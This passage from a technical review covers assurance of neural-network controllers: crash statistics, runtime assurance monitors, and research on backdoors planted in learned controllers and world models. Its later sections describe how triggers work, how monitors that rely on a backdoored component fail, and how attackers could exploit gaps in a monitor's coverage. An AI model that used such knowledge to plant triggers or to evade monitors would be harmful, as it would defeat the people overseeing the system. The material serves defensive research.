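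*TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning module of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in realistic simulated traffic for about 6,000 episodes, which took 936 hours to run. The planner crashed 4.16 times per thousand miles, or once every 240 miles. The study puts the rate for an average human driver at one crash in about 540,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times lower. At the planner's crash rate, 24,000 miles of plain simulation would give the 10 percent precision mentioned above, but a planner that crashed as rarely as the average human driver would need 54 million miles.

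### Conformal bounds

Conformal methods use a limited number of test runs to give a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. Suppose engineers make no further changes to the braking controller, run 999 test stops, and record how much farther the car travelled each time than their model predicted. The largest excess is 1.8 metres. If the next stop comes from the same conditions, so that all thousand stops were equally likely to occur in any order, the chance that its excess is larger than all the others is at most one in a thousand. Adding a margin of 1.8 metres to the predicted distance is therefore enough with probability of at least 99.9 percent.

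The engineers need no theory of how the network works and no assumption about how the errors are distributed. But n runs cannot support an error probability below 1/(n + 1), so a guarantee of one in a billion would need almost a billion runs. The 99.9 percent is also an average over all the sets of 999 stops the engineers might have drawn, and an unlucky set may give a margin that fails more often. The 3/n formula guards against unlucky sets with 95 percent confidence, which is why it allows up to three failures per thousand for about the same amount of testing.

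Like the bounds on generalisation, the guarantee no longer holds if the controller steers the car into states that did not occur in the test stops. Treating each complete run as one observation avoids part of this problem. The guarantee also no longer holds if engineers change the network after seeing the results.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) presents conformal bounds on perception errors as a way to connect a neural network to the rest of a system. The Hamilton-Jacobi proofs described earlier need such a bound on the camera's error. A conformal bound has some chance of failing, and a proof that relied on one would carry that chance too, so it would no longer hold for certain.

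### From the simulator to the road

Running a simulator for longer does not reduce its systematic errors. Suppose the simulated brakes slow a car at 8 metres per second squared and the real brakes at 7. A car travelling at 20 metres per second then stops in 25 metres in the simulator and 28.6 metres on the road. A network that always starts braking fully with 27 metres left would stop in time in every simulated test, however many were run, but would overshoot by 1.6 metres on the road.

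There is a simple inequality for this gap. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the real world give to any event. Then

p(real) ≤ p(simulated) + δ

Engineers can use a simulator to prove a failure rate of one in a billion only if they know that δ is below one in a billion. Measuring δ directly would take as much real driving as the simulator was meant to replace. Simulation is therefore more convincing as a way to find failures, which engineers can try to reproduce on the machine, than as evidence of a very low failure rate.

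This weakness could make the TeraSim crash rate either too low or too high. The simulator gave Autoware perfect information about surrounding vehicles and traffic lights, so the rate includes no crashes from faulty perception. If the simulated drivers are more aggressive than real ones, or react less sensibly to a hesitant self-driving car, the rate is too high. The comparison with human drivers also uses a simulated rate for Autoware and a rate from real roads for the humans.

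Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the one who had to respond. This is useful evidence about situations in which people fail. But the sample contains only crashes that humans had, so it could not reveal situations that people handle easily and the Waymo system does not.

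### The record of driverless taxis

Evidence from real-world use doesn't depend on how closely a simulator matches reality, and Waymo has published far more of it than its competitors. Its cars combine learned components with conventional software, detailed maps and remote human assistance, so the record is evidence about the whole service rather than a single neural network.

The latest peer-reviewed comparison covers 127 million driverless miles. *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026), a trade magazine's reprint of Waymo's own account, reports 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same places, on the same days of the week and at the same times of day. More than half of the difference arose between 8 pm and 4 am. Matching the hours matters because Waymo's share of miles driven overnight is about four times that of human drivers. Human crash rates between midnight and 4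 am are two to six times the average, so a benchmark that ignored the time of day would understate Waymo's advantage.

An earlier peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), sorted the crashes from 56.7 million miles into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

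The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, provides an independent check. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 incidents involving several companies' automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 0.32 times the human rate (95 percent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the small number of Waymo crashes, since the human rate is based on 900,509 crashes.

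Waymo's own figures, which extend to June 2026 and 271.3 million miles, are similar in relative terms:

| Source | Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | Crashes worth reporting to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues | Crashes with injuries | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% fewer |
| Waymo | Crashes with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
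| Waymo | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row corresponds to about three crashes, compared with the 58 that the benchmark predicts. A 95 percent interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be between about 85 and 99 percent.

The size of Waymo's advantage over human drivers depends considerably on the choice of benchmark. For crashes with injuries in San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues calculate a human rate of 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71. Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area and count only crashes that the police recorded. Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most, and adds an allowance for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people do not report. Both choices are defensible. Waymo's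 rate in the city, 0.67, is 90 percent below its own benchmark and about 47 percent below that of Teoh and colleagues. Across all cities, dropping the allowance for unreported crashes would cut Waymo's advantage from 82 to about 74 percent.

Critics have other objections. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample's crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved, and that airbag deployments, which occur whether or not anyone is inside, show a similar reduction. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues caution that beating it does not make a system "safe". Human-driven cars are also older on average. Waymo cites an insurance study of 25 million miles that found 90 percent fewer injury claims for its cars than for recent human-driven models. Quartz (2026) reports analysts'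 concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The comparisons also leave out freeways.

None of these objections seems large enough to reverse the result for ordinary crashes, but Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough for a statistical comparison of deaths. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would be expected to have about 1.1 in its 50 million miles. It had none, but a fleet as dangerous as the human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time.

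By June 2026, Waymo had almost reached the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. However, their figure assumes one unchanging system and no deaths. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because each release has too few on its own. The record is therefore good evidence about how the company develops and releases software, but weaker evidence about its latest release.

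Other companies publish little or no mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types across every company that reports to the US regulator. This method can show that a fleet has an unusual share of one kind of crash, but not how often it crashes.

### What investigators find

Investigating a single event can reveal a failure that an overall rate hides. Teoh and colleagues describe a crash in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian, probably causing further injuries. The US road safety regulator investigated, and Cruise ended its driverless operations in October 2023. In a table of crash rates, this event would appear only as one collision started by another vehicle, but the important failure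 came after the impact, when the Cruise car moved while a person was in contact with it. Engineers can turn that finding into a requirement for what a car must do after an impact and test every later version against it.

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated an Uber development vehicle that killed a pedestrian in 2018. In 2026 it opened an investigation into a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone and caused minor injuries. The Waymo case is one of roughly 180 injury crashes in the company's own count, so it hardly changes the average crash rate, but investigating it could reveal a weakness around schools that is not visible in the average. Investigations begin after an event, so they cannot find a fault that has not yet had a visible effect.

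Learned controllers in cooling systems or chemical plants would need similar records before their hours in service could count as evidence. Operators would have to record how long the network was in control, what they counted as a failure, and how the previous controller performed in the same plant. They would also need to log every intervention. The Safety Cage on the InnoCube satellite, for example, can switch off the neural network, so a year without an accident might mean either that the network behaved well or that the cage repeatedly stopped it.

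### Inputs that only an adversary would supply

A failure rate combines two things: which inputs make the controller fail, and how often the surroundings supply them. In symbols,

p = the sum of P(x) over all inputs x that cause a failure

Butler and Finelli attribute all randomness in software failures to the system's surroundings, but an attacker can deliberately create conditions that would rarely arise by chance. If ordinary traffic would produce the painted mark from the earlier backdoor example once in 10¹⁵ hours, three billion hours of testing would have about a three-in-a-million chance of including it. A test without failures would therefore provide almost no evidence about how the controller responds to the mark.

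Running more tests does little to find a backdoor's trigger. If the trigger is a mark made of 64 squares, each black or white, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible patterns, and a simulator that tried a million per second would need more than half a million years to try them all. Falsification looks for failures by following a safety score downward, but the score may stay flat until the whole pattern is present. Rare-event simulation assigns the pattern almost no probability, if it generates it at all. A conformal guarantee does not cover the pattern, because the attacker's obstacle does not come from the same conditions as the test stops. Cryptographers have proved that for some backdoors no efficient program can find the trigger by querying the network.

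Service hours also cannot rule out a backdoor, because until an attacker chooses to use it, the fleet builds up the same clean record as a fleet without one. Every car runs the same weights, so the first failures could occur in many cars on the same day.

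## Runtime assurance with a simpler backup controller

A neural network could give a dangerous command even after a long record without failures. Designers can assume that it will, and add a simpler controller that takes over before the command does harm. Engineers call this runtime assurance. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and a second set of brakes.

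### The Simplex design

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace it to a 1998 paper on upgrading control software safely. An untrusted controller, here the neural network, normally runs the machine. A backup controller performs less well but is simple enough to verify. A monitor tracks the machine's state, and a switch transfers control to the backup when the network is about to make the machine unsafe.

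Since a car can be past saving before it hits anything, the monitor has to do more than watch for collisions. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, base its decisions on a safe set S, containing only states from which the backup can keep the machine out of trouble indefinitely. Once the backup is in control, the machine must stay in S. At every step, the monitor predicts where the network's command would lead and applies the rule

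if f(x, u_net) is in S, send u_net; otherwise, send u_backup

If the machine starts in S, it can never leave. When the monitor accepts the network's command, the next state is in S because the monitor has just checked that it is. When the monitor rejects the command, the backup keeps the machine in S. This argument doesn't depend on how the network works, so engineers can retrain or replace the network without repeating the proof.

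The argument depends on the backup, the monitor, the switch and the model f, and a small mistake in any of them can invalidate it. Hobbs and colleagues, for example, print one switching condition with its inequality reversed. Read literally, it would keep the backup in control while the system was well inside the safe set and return control to the untrusted controller near the edge. The surrounding text makes the intended condition clear, but the same mistake in a monitor's code would remove the protection near the edge of the safe set, where it is needed.

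### When the backup must take over

Suppose the braking car has a backup that simply brakes as hard as it can. On a wet road it can count on a deceleration of b = 5 metres per second squared, and up to τ = 0.5 seconds may pass between the monitor's decision and the start of braking. The backup must take over by the distance

d = v²/(2b) + vτ

At 20 metres per second, the car needs 50 metres to stop, 40 for braking and 10 for the delay. If the monitor checks the state every tenth of a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks, so the monitor may have to act at distances of up to 52 metres.

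The formula assumes the car holds its speed during the delay. If the network accelerated the car at 3 metres per second squared for that half second, the car would reach 21.5 metres per second and need almost 57 metres in total to stop. The designer has to allow for the worst command the network could give, or prevent the network from accelerating the car near an obstacle.

Most machines lack a safe set with such a simple formula, but the monitor can instead simulate the backup controller from the predicted state and check that the path stays within the limits and ends in a known safe state, such as at rest. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) works this way, with a human pilot as the untrusted controller. In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 feet in under ten seconds.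 Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Simulating the backup during operation can also relax the requirement to verify it in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) allows even a neural network to act as the backup. In the general approach described by Hobbs and colleagues, the backup only proposes paths, and the monitor checks each one. If a path fails, the machine follows the last one that passed. In one of the case studies by Mehmood and colleagues, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. Engineers still have to trust the monitor and its model of the aircraft.

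### Filters that correct the command

A Simplex switch replaces the network's command completely. A control barrier filter changes the command as little as possible. Hobbs and colleagues give the problem that it solves at every step:

minimise ‖u − u_net‖² over all commands u that the machine can carry out

subject to aᵢ(x)u + bᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every safety constraint i

The constraints come from barrier functions, such as the braking car's h = d − v²/(2b). A common constraint allows h to fall only in proportion to its size, at a rate of at most γh. For the car, this becomes a minimum amount of braking:

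u ≥ b(1 − γh/v)

If the network brakes harder than this, the filter passes its command on. Otherwise, the filter raises the braking to the minimum. With γ = 1 per second, b = 5 and a speed of 20 metres per second, and ignoring the delay, the filter requires no braking at 60 metres, 2.5 metres per second squared at 50 metres, 3.75 at 45 metres and the full 5 at 40 metres. The passengers would feel gradual braking instead of a sudden stop.

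The filter's guarantee holds only if every safe state has at least one allowed command. If the brakes could deliver a deceleration of only 4 metres per second squared, no command would be allowed at 40 metres. Filters also usually need derivatives of the barrier function, which take much more computation for a complicated machine.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoid both the optimisation and the derivatives by mixing two commands:

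u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup, with λ = e^(−βh) while h is positive

Here h is the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have if the backup took over now, and β sets how late and how sharply the filter intervenes. λ is close to zero far from any limit, where the pilot has control, and rises to 1 at the limit, where the backup has full control.

### Flights of the X-62A VISTA

The X-62A VISTA is an F-16 that software can fly, including machine-learned agents. Its flights with such agents have supported Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that one team trained a liquid time-constant network, a newer type of neural network, and flew the aircraft with it within six months, whereas training for the DARPA programme could take years. It also says that VISTA does not yet use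 real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. These flights show that a learned controller can fly a fighter, but not how often a trusted backup had to intervene.

Singletary and colleagues tested their filter on the same aircraft in September 2024, with a human pilot in place of the agent. The pilot tried to break the limits. The backup was a level 180-degree turn. The team completed 14 test points in five flights.

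| Limit | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load of 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Exceeded by fractions of a g |
| Altitude of 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Pushed up against the ceiling, then down against the floor | Held, with mild bouncing near the limits |
| Edge of a restricted area | Flew straight at it, then tried for about 25 seconds to roll into it | Held, with the filter in almost full control |
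| Restricted area and altitude floor | Approached both at once in a shallow dive | Both held, and the pilot then took over to end the test |
| All three kinds of limit | Attacked them repeatedly for ten minutes | Area and floor held, load slightly exceeded |

Singletary and colleagues report a 100 percent success rate, but they count small excesses in load as successes. These excesses occurred because the filter capped only the commanded load, and the real aircraft's response was more complex than the model predicted. The model represents the aircraft as a point with eight state variables and omits wind. Singletary also runs a company that develops such filters, so an independent replication would be valuable. Even so, the filter faced an expert who knew the limits and tried to break them, which is a much harder test than ordinary flying. The team did not fly the same attacks without the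 filter, so the pilot's requests are the only indication of what it prevented.

Less evidence from flight exists for filters combined with learned controllers. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a filter around a network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of VISTA, where the filter had to steer the simulated aircraft away from another. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the hazards of a formation flight with a neural network controller. The plan relies on runtime assurance to prevent collisions, keeps a human safety pilot ready to take over, and rules out interference by an adversary.

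### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A barrier filter requires the machine's state. When that state comes from a camera, the monitor must also check whether the network can interpret the image. An out-of-distribution monitor scores how much each input differs from the training data and switches to the backup controller when the score passes a threshold. In their joint report, EASA and Daedalean treat such detection as part of the safety assessment.

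The usefulness of these monitors depends on how often they switch to the backup for a harmless input (a false alarm) and how often they fail to detect a dangerous one (a missed detection). Suppose the car's camera takes ten images per second, or 36,000 per hour. A monitor that wrongly flags one image in 1,000 would interrupt the drive 36 times an hour. To cause only one false alarm in 1,000 hours, it could wrongly flag at most one image in 36 million.

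Engineers can raise the threshold, but the monitor will then miss more unfamiliar images. They can also require several flagged images in a row before the system switches, but each extra image adds a tenth of a second to the delay and 2 metres to the switching distance. If unfamiliar images would cause a crash every 10,000 hours without the monitor, and the monitor misses 5 percent of them, they will still cause one every 200,000 hours. That is a large improvement, but still 5,000 times the rate that aviation allows for catastrophic failures.

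How many needless interventions are acceptable depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a lift whose doors reopen for no reason does little harm, since people can take the stairs. But one pilot said that a single false pull-up by Auto GCAS would probably lead pilots to turn it off, and they would then lose its protection.

### ASTM F3269

The standards organisation ASTM publishes F3269, a design standard for runtime assurance in aircraft. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), covered drones. The second, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft. It presents runtime assurance as an alternative to assurance at design time for functions whose developers cannot produce the usual records.

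The standard surrounds the untrusted function with a safety monitor, a switch, one or more recovery functions and an input manager that checks incoming data. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped draft the second edition, describe two central requirements. First, the trusted parts must meet the design assurance level that the untrusted function would have needed. If a neural network performs a level A function, the monitor, switch and recovery functions must all meet level A. Second, every point where the network may operate must have a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the designers must add it or rule out using the network there.

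This arrangement may avoid the need to assure a neural network at level A, for which no accepted method exists. It also lets developers improve the network after certification with little further approval work. An appendix applies the standard to an autopilot that continues to learn in flight, with the human pilot as a second backup.

F3269 is voluntary, and publication alone does not make an ASTM standard an accepted way to comply with FAA rules. The FAA announces its acceptance separately, as it did for another ASTM standard in *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2025). ASTM says only that it anticipates F3269 will provide a means to accept functions that are hard to certify. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA promises to use industry standards "as appropriate". An FAA software specialist helped draft the second edition of F3269,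 which suggests interest but is not approval. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a research report that assessed runtime assurance among other ways to reduce risk, still recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

### Problems with the backup

A backup controller can stop a car, but many machines cannot be made safe so simply. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that an aeroplane could circle and a spacecraft could enter a safe orbit. These options may be unavailable when they are most needed, such as when an aeroplane is about to land. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) applies runtime assurance to an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin automatically. Stopping the insulin protects a patient from low blood sugar for a while, but eventually causes dangerously high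 blood sugar. The backup for such a device therefore has to be a competent controller, which is harder to verify than a mechanism that only switches the device off.

Wrong sensor readings can make the monitor fail as well as the network. If the car's distance sensor reads 15 metres too high, the backup takes over at a true distance of 35 metres instead of 50. The car travels 10 metres during the delay and brakes over the remaining 25, so it hits the obstacle at about 12 metres per second, or 44 kilometres per hour. Auto GCAS checks its supporting systems and does not act if one has failed, because a faulty navigation reading could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. But a reading that is wrong by 15 metres may look plausible, and the monitor can detect the error only by comparing the reading with an independent sensor.

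A cautious backup can also take over earlier than necessary. On a dry road with brakes that deliver 8 metres per second squared, the car needs only 35 metres to stop, including the delay, but a backup designed for wet roads takes over at 50. The VISTA filter likewise intervened fairly far from the altitude floor. To decide how late Auto GCAS could act, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers then aimed for recoveries that begin less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late. In experiments on a simulated electricity microgrid, *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) found that its automatic rule also switched only shortly before a violation became unavoidable.

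Takeovers can also create hazards. On the dry road, the car slows faster than the switching rule assumes, so after about 0.7 seconds of braking the rule would let the network take over again. If the network then released the brakes, the backup would soon have to return, and the car would brake in repeated jerks as it approached the obstacle. A latched switch prevents this by keeping the backup in control until a further condition is met, such as the car coming to a stop. The original Simplex design never returned control. Phan and colleagues developed rules for returning it, and they retrain the network after a takeover so that fewer takeovers are needed. Blending does not completely solve the problem either, as the bouncing near VISTA's altitude limits showed. A stronger filter could have reduced the bouncing, but the team wanted to leave the pilot some control.

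Limits can also conflict. For example, an aircraft may be about to hit the ground and enter a restricted area at the same time. Hobbs and colleagues describe one system that deals with the most serious danger first, so it might avoid the ground by flying into the restricted area. A single backup that considers both limits could find a better manoeuvre, but would cost more to develop and verify.

### Containing a network with a backdoor

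Runtime assurance has an unusual advantage against backdoors because it can work without anyone finding them. Suppose a mark painted on the obstacle stops the braking network from braking. If the monitor measures distance with its own radar, it detects when the car reaches the switching distance and switches to the backup, whatever caused the network to misbehave. In a related result, the microgrid study reports that the system still met its safety requirements when the neural controller was attacked through its inputs.

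The protection disappears if the monitor relies on the part that contains the backdoor. A network that estimates distance from camera images could report a clear road when the mark appears, and a monitor that used this estimate would not intervene. If the attacker put the mark in the training data, an out-of-distribution monitor built from the same data may classify it as normal. The buyer needs trusted parts with separate sensors and data, preferably from a different supplier. Nagarajan and colleagues add that designers must protect the monitor from corruption by the network's output.

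The network can also cause harm while staying inside the proved envelope, which for the braking car covers only the obstacle ahead. Suppose the road ahead is clear, a truck is following 20 metres behind at the same 20 metres per second, and the network brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The car stops in 25 metres, so the truck has 45 metres in which to stop. If its driver takes one second to react and the truck slows at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 60 metres and hits the car. The monitor detects no violation, because hard braking always keeps the car away from obstacles in front. Designers could add a limit for traffic behind, but it would sometimes conflict with the limit for obstacles ahead.

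Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) says that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but that the architecture prevents this from affecting safety. The architecture can do so only for effects that the designers thought to limit. During some of the VISTA tests, the aircraft lost speed rapidly while the filter was enforcing its limits on load, altitude and position. Singletary and colleagues suggest limiting the pitch angle and the angle of attack in future. They discovered this gap in test flights, but an attacker who found a similar gap first could design a backdoor to exploit it.

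Auto GCAS is also designed not to act during landing or refuelling, at very low speed, or when the angle of attack is too high, because its manoeuvre might do more harm than good. These exceptions are sensible with a human pilot, but they leave gaps in protection when an untrusted network is in control, and the network might be able to trigger some of them by flying too slowly. Under F3269's coverage requirement, the designers would have to add another monitor and recovery function for those conditions or keep the network from operating in them.

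A backup's rare failures also matter more if the network has a backdoor. Suppose the network gives a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours and the backup fails once in 10,000 takeovers. If the failures are independent, an accident happens about once in 100 million hours. An attacker who can trigger the dangerous command at will doesn't have to wait for the network to make a mistake, so one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. The backup still stops nearly every attack, but an attacker who can reach a large fleet may be able to make 10,000 attempts in a day.

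## Experiments with backdoors in learned controllers

A backup controller can limit the harm from an undiscovered backdoor, but only if its designers thought to guard against that harm. Buyers therefore have good reason to look for backdoors before they install a network. Researchers have planted backdoors in their own controllers, nearly always in simulation, to learn what a backdoor could do and whether a buyer could find or remove it.

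### Who could plant one

The largest study of the problem is TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes several kinds of people who could plant a backdoor. A data supplier can corrupt the examples a network learns from. Large public datasets are especially exposed because parts of them are hosted at web addresses that can change owners. A training contractor controls the whole process and can test the backdoor before delivery. The publisher of a model that others reuse can alter it before release. An insider already has the necessary access. Reese and colleagues cite a news report that an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance sabotaged the training of a model, though few details are public.

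Unlike an accidental fault, a backdoor is deliberately planted by someone who knows how to activate it. An attacker finds an adversarial input after training, by searching for a weakness in an honestly trained network. Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, describe an adversarial input as a small change to one particular input, whereas a typical backdoor trigger works on almost any input.

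Even networks trained without tampering learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit some of these much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these exploitable shortcuts "natural Trojans". An engineer who finds such a shortcut has found a real weakness, but may not be able to tell whether someone planted it.

### Why controllers are a special case

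An image classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, so a tester can count the wrong ones. A controller outputs numbers, and a slightly wrong number can be enough to cause an accident. Suppose a backdoor makes the braking car slow at 7.2 metres per second squared instead of 8. From 20 metres per second, the car then needs 27.8 metres to stop instead of 25, so it hits an obstacle 26 metres away. No single command looks obviously wrong, and a network without a backdoor might make errors of the same size if it copies an expert imperfectly.

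The trigger can also be an ordinary physical state, such as a certain position and heading. The attacker then doesn't need to tamper with a sensor or paint a mark on anything, and the sensor logs contain only plausible readings. Reese and colleagues consider such triggers more realistic for machines that act in the world, because an attacker could rarely alter a signal between the sensor and the network.

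Each command affects every later state, so a backdoor can cause harm even after its trigger disappears. For example, a car may already be unable to avoid a crash by the time the network behaves normally again.

### From video games to a wheeled robot

Research on backdoors began with images. In 2017, the BadNets study showed that a small visual mark could make a network misread a stop sign. In 2020, the TrojDRL study planted backdoors in networks that had learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning. In 2021, researchers studying traffic control planted backdoors in learned systems for relieving congestion and looked for triggers that would cause unsafe traffic. *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Younesi, Lucia and Youssef, 2026) reviews this work and concludes that controllers have received much less attention than vision and speech.

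TrojAI's experiments progressed from simple grid worlds to a simulated wheeled vehicle that had to reach a target and avoid an obstacle. Other objects moved around the vehicle without getting in its way. A backdoored controller pursued the obstacle instead of the target when these objects moved in a certain formation relative to the vehicle, but not when they moved at random.

Younesi and colleagues simulated a two-wheeled robot that monitors stock in a shop and returns to a charging station. Its neural network takes five inputs (the robot's position and heading, and the coordinates of its destination) and sets the speed of each wheel. The network imitated a conventional controller fairly well, with about 5.5 percent more tracking error. In their threat model, an attacker tampers with the network after training, for example through a software update, so that the backdoor activates when the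 robot is in a small zone around the charging station.

In one scenario the robot stopped just short of the charger, which staff might take for an ordinary malfunction. In the other, its wheels suddenly sped up to about ten times normal. Younesi and colleagues measured how active the backdoor was by dividing the average change it made to the wheel speeds by the largest change the attacker intended.

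| Scenario | Activation inside the trigger zone | Activation outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot stops | 0.901 | 0.011 |
| Robot speeds up | 0.925 | 0.034 |

These figures measure interference with the wheels, not the chance of a collision. The 0.034 is a fraction of the largest intended change, which was nine times the normal speed, so wheel speeds outside the zone were wrong by about 30 percent on average. Much of that error probably arose close to the zone, since Younesi and colleagues report nearly normal commands until the robot reached it. A tester who compared the wheel speeds with those of the original controller might still have noticed the error.

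The study tested no defences, but this robot should be relatively easy to protect. A fixed limit on wheel speed would prevent the sudden acceleration. Because the network has only five inputs, engineers could also try to prove that it never commands an excessive speed and never stops the robot before it arrives. They might also detect the tampering by comparing the delivered network with its documented design, because the tampering changes the controller's structure. Reese and colleagues consider structural changes easier to discover than changes hidden in the weights.

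### Backdoors in world models

A world model is a network that predicts how a machine's surroundings will respond to its actions. Engineers can use one to train a controller on simulated experience, or to plan by comparing the predicted results of many possible actions. Large world models are expensive to train, so engineers may increasingly download pretrained ones.

In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) asked whether the publisher of such a model could take over a controller someone else builds with it. In their experiments, the attacker controls only the published model. The buyer chooses the task, uses clean data and never sees the trigger. The backdoor distorts the model's predictions so that the buyer's own training or planning produces the action the attacker wants.

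| Simulated task | Clean model, no trigger | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm reaches a target | 81% | 78% | 11% |
| Agent moves between two rooms | 88% | 87% | 29% |
| Agent pushes an object into place | 90% | 82% | 1% |
| Arm manipulates a cube | 72% | 67% | 25% |
| Two-legged robot walks | 958 points | 961 points | 42 points |
| Cheetah-like robot runs | 874 points | 861 points | 1 point |
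| Four-legged robot walks | 697 points | 519 points | 209 points |
| Two-legged robot runs | 491 points | 445 points | 40 points |

The percentages are success rates for systems that plan with the model, and the points are scores for controllers trained inside it. In the last row, the attacker had prepared the model for walking, but the buyer trained the robot to run. The robot still failed, even though the attacker lost control of two of its six joints.

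An unfamiliar image can also disrupt a network that has no backdoor, so Riaño and colleagues tested the trigger on controllers built on clean models. The walking robot scored 940 points with and without the trigger, and the running cheetah's score fell only from 887 to 875. The trigger therefore does little harm unless the model contains the backdoor.

In one test, the trigger appeared halfway through the arm's task. The arm performed the attacker's chosen action while the trigger was present, then returned to its own task and completed it every time. This kind of recovery is possible when an attack delays a task by a few seconds, but not when it has already caused a car to hit something.

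The backdoor was sometimes poorly hidden. The four-legged robot lost a quarter of its normal score, which a buyer with a clean model for comparison would notice. Riaño and colleagues also compared the prediction errors of four backdoored models with those of seven clean ones. Three of the four fell within the normal range, and the fourth stood out. Making the trigger very faint also had a drawback for the attacker, because the arm's normal success rate then averaged only 45 percent and varied widely between training runs.

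### Whether it has happened outside the laboratory

Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". They had run TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on a widely used system. People have uploaded malicious models to such repositories, but those ran harmful code on the user's computer and did not rely on hidden triggers. None of these studies reports a confirmed backdoor in a deployed controller.

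The lack of reported attacks is only moderately reassuring, because few learned controllers are in service for attackers to target, and a backdoor causes no accident to investigate until someone activates it. The experiments show that such attacks are feasible in simulation, but they can't be used to estimate how often someone will attempt one.

### Reconstructing the trigger

The best-known way to look for a backdoor is to try to reconstruct its trigger. For each label a classifier can give, a program searches for the smallest change that would make the network assign that label to almost any image. A network that recognises 43 kinds of road sign therefore needs 43 searches. If one label needs a much smaller change than the others, it may be the target of a backdoor.

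A controller has no such list, since the braking command could be any number from 0 to 8, and the attacker might want 0, 7.2, or a slow oscillation. A large change in the command isn't suspicious in itself, because a good controller brakes much harder when the obstacle is closer. If the trigger is an ordinary state, there may be no added pattern to reconstruct. For similar reasons, Younesi and colleagues doubt that Neural Cleanse, an early method of this kind, would work well on robot controllers.

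Riaño and colleagues adapted a reconstruction method to world models and scored how consistently the reconstructed change affected each one. When given information that only the attacker would have, the method separated backdoored models from clean ones. Without that information, backdoored models scored 0.66 to 0.95 and clean ones 0.28 to 0.95, so no threshold could reliably separate them.

### The TrojAI results

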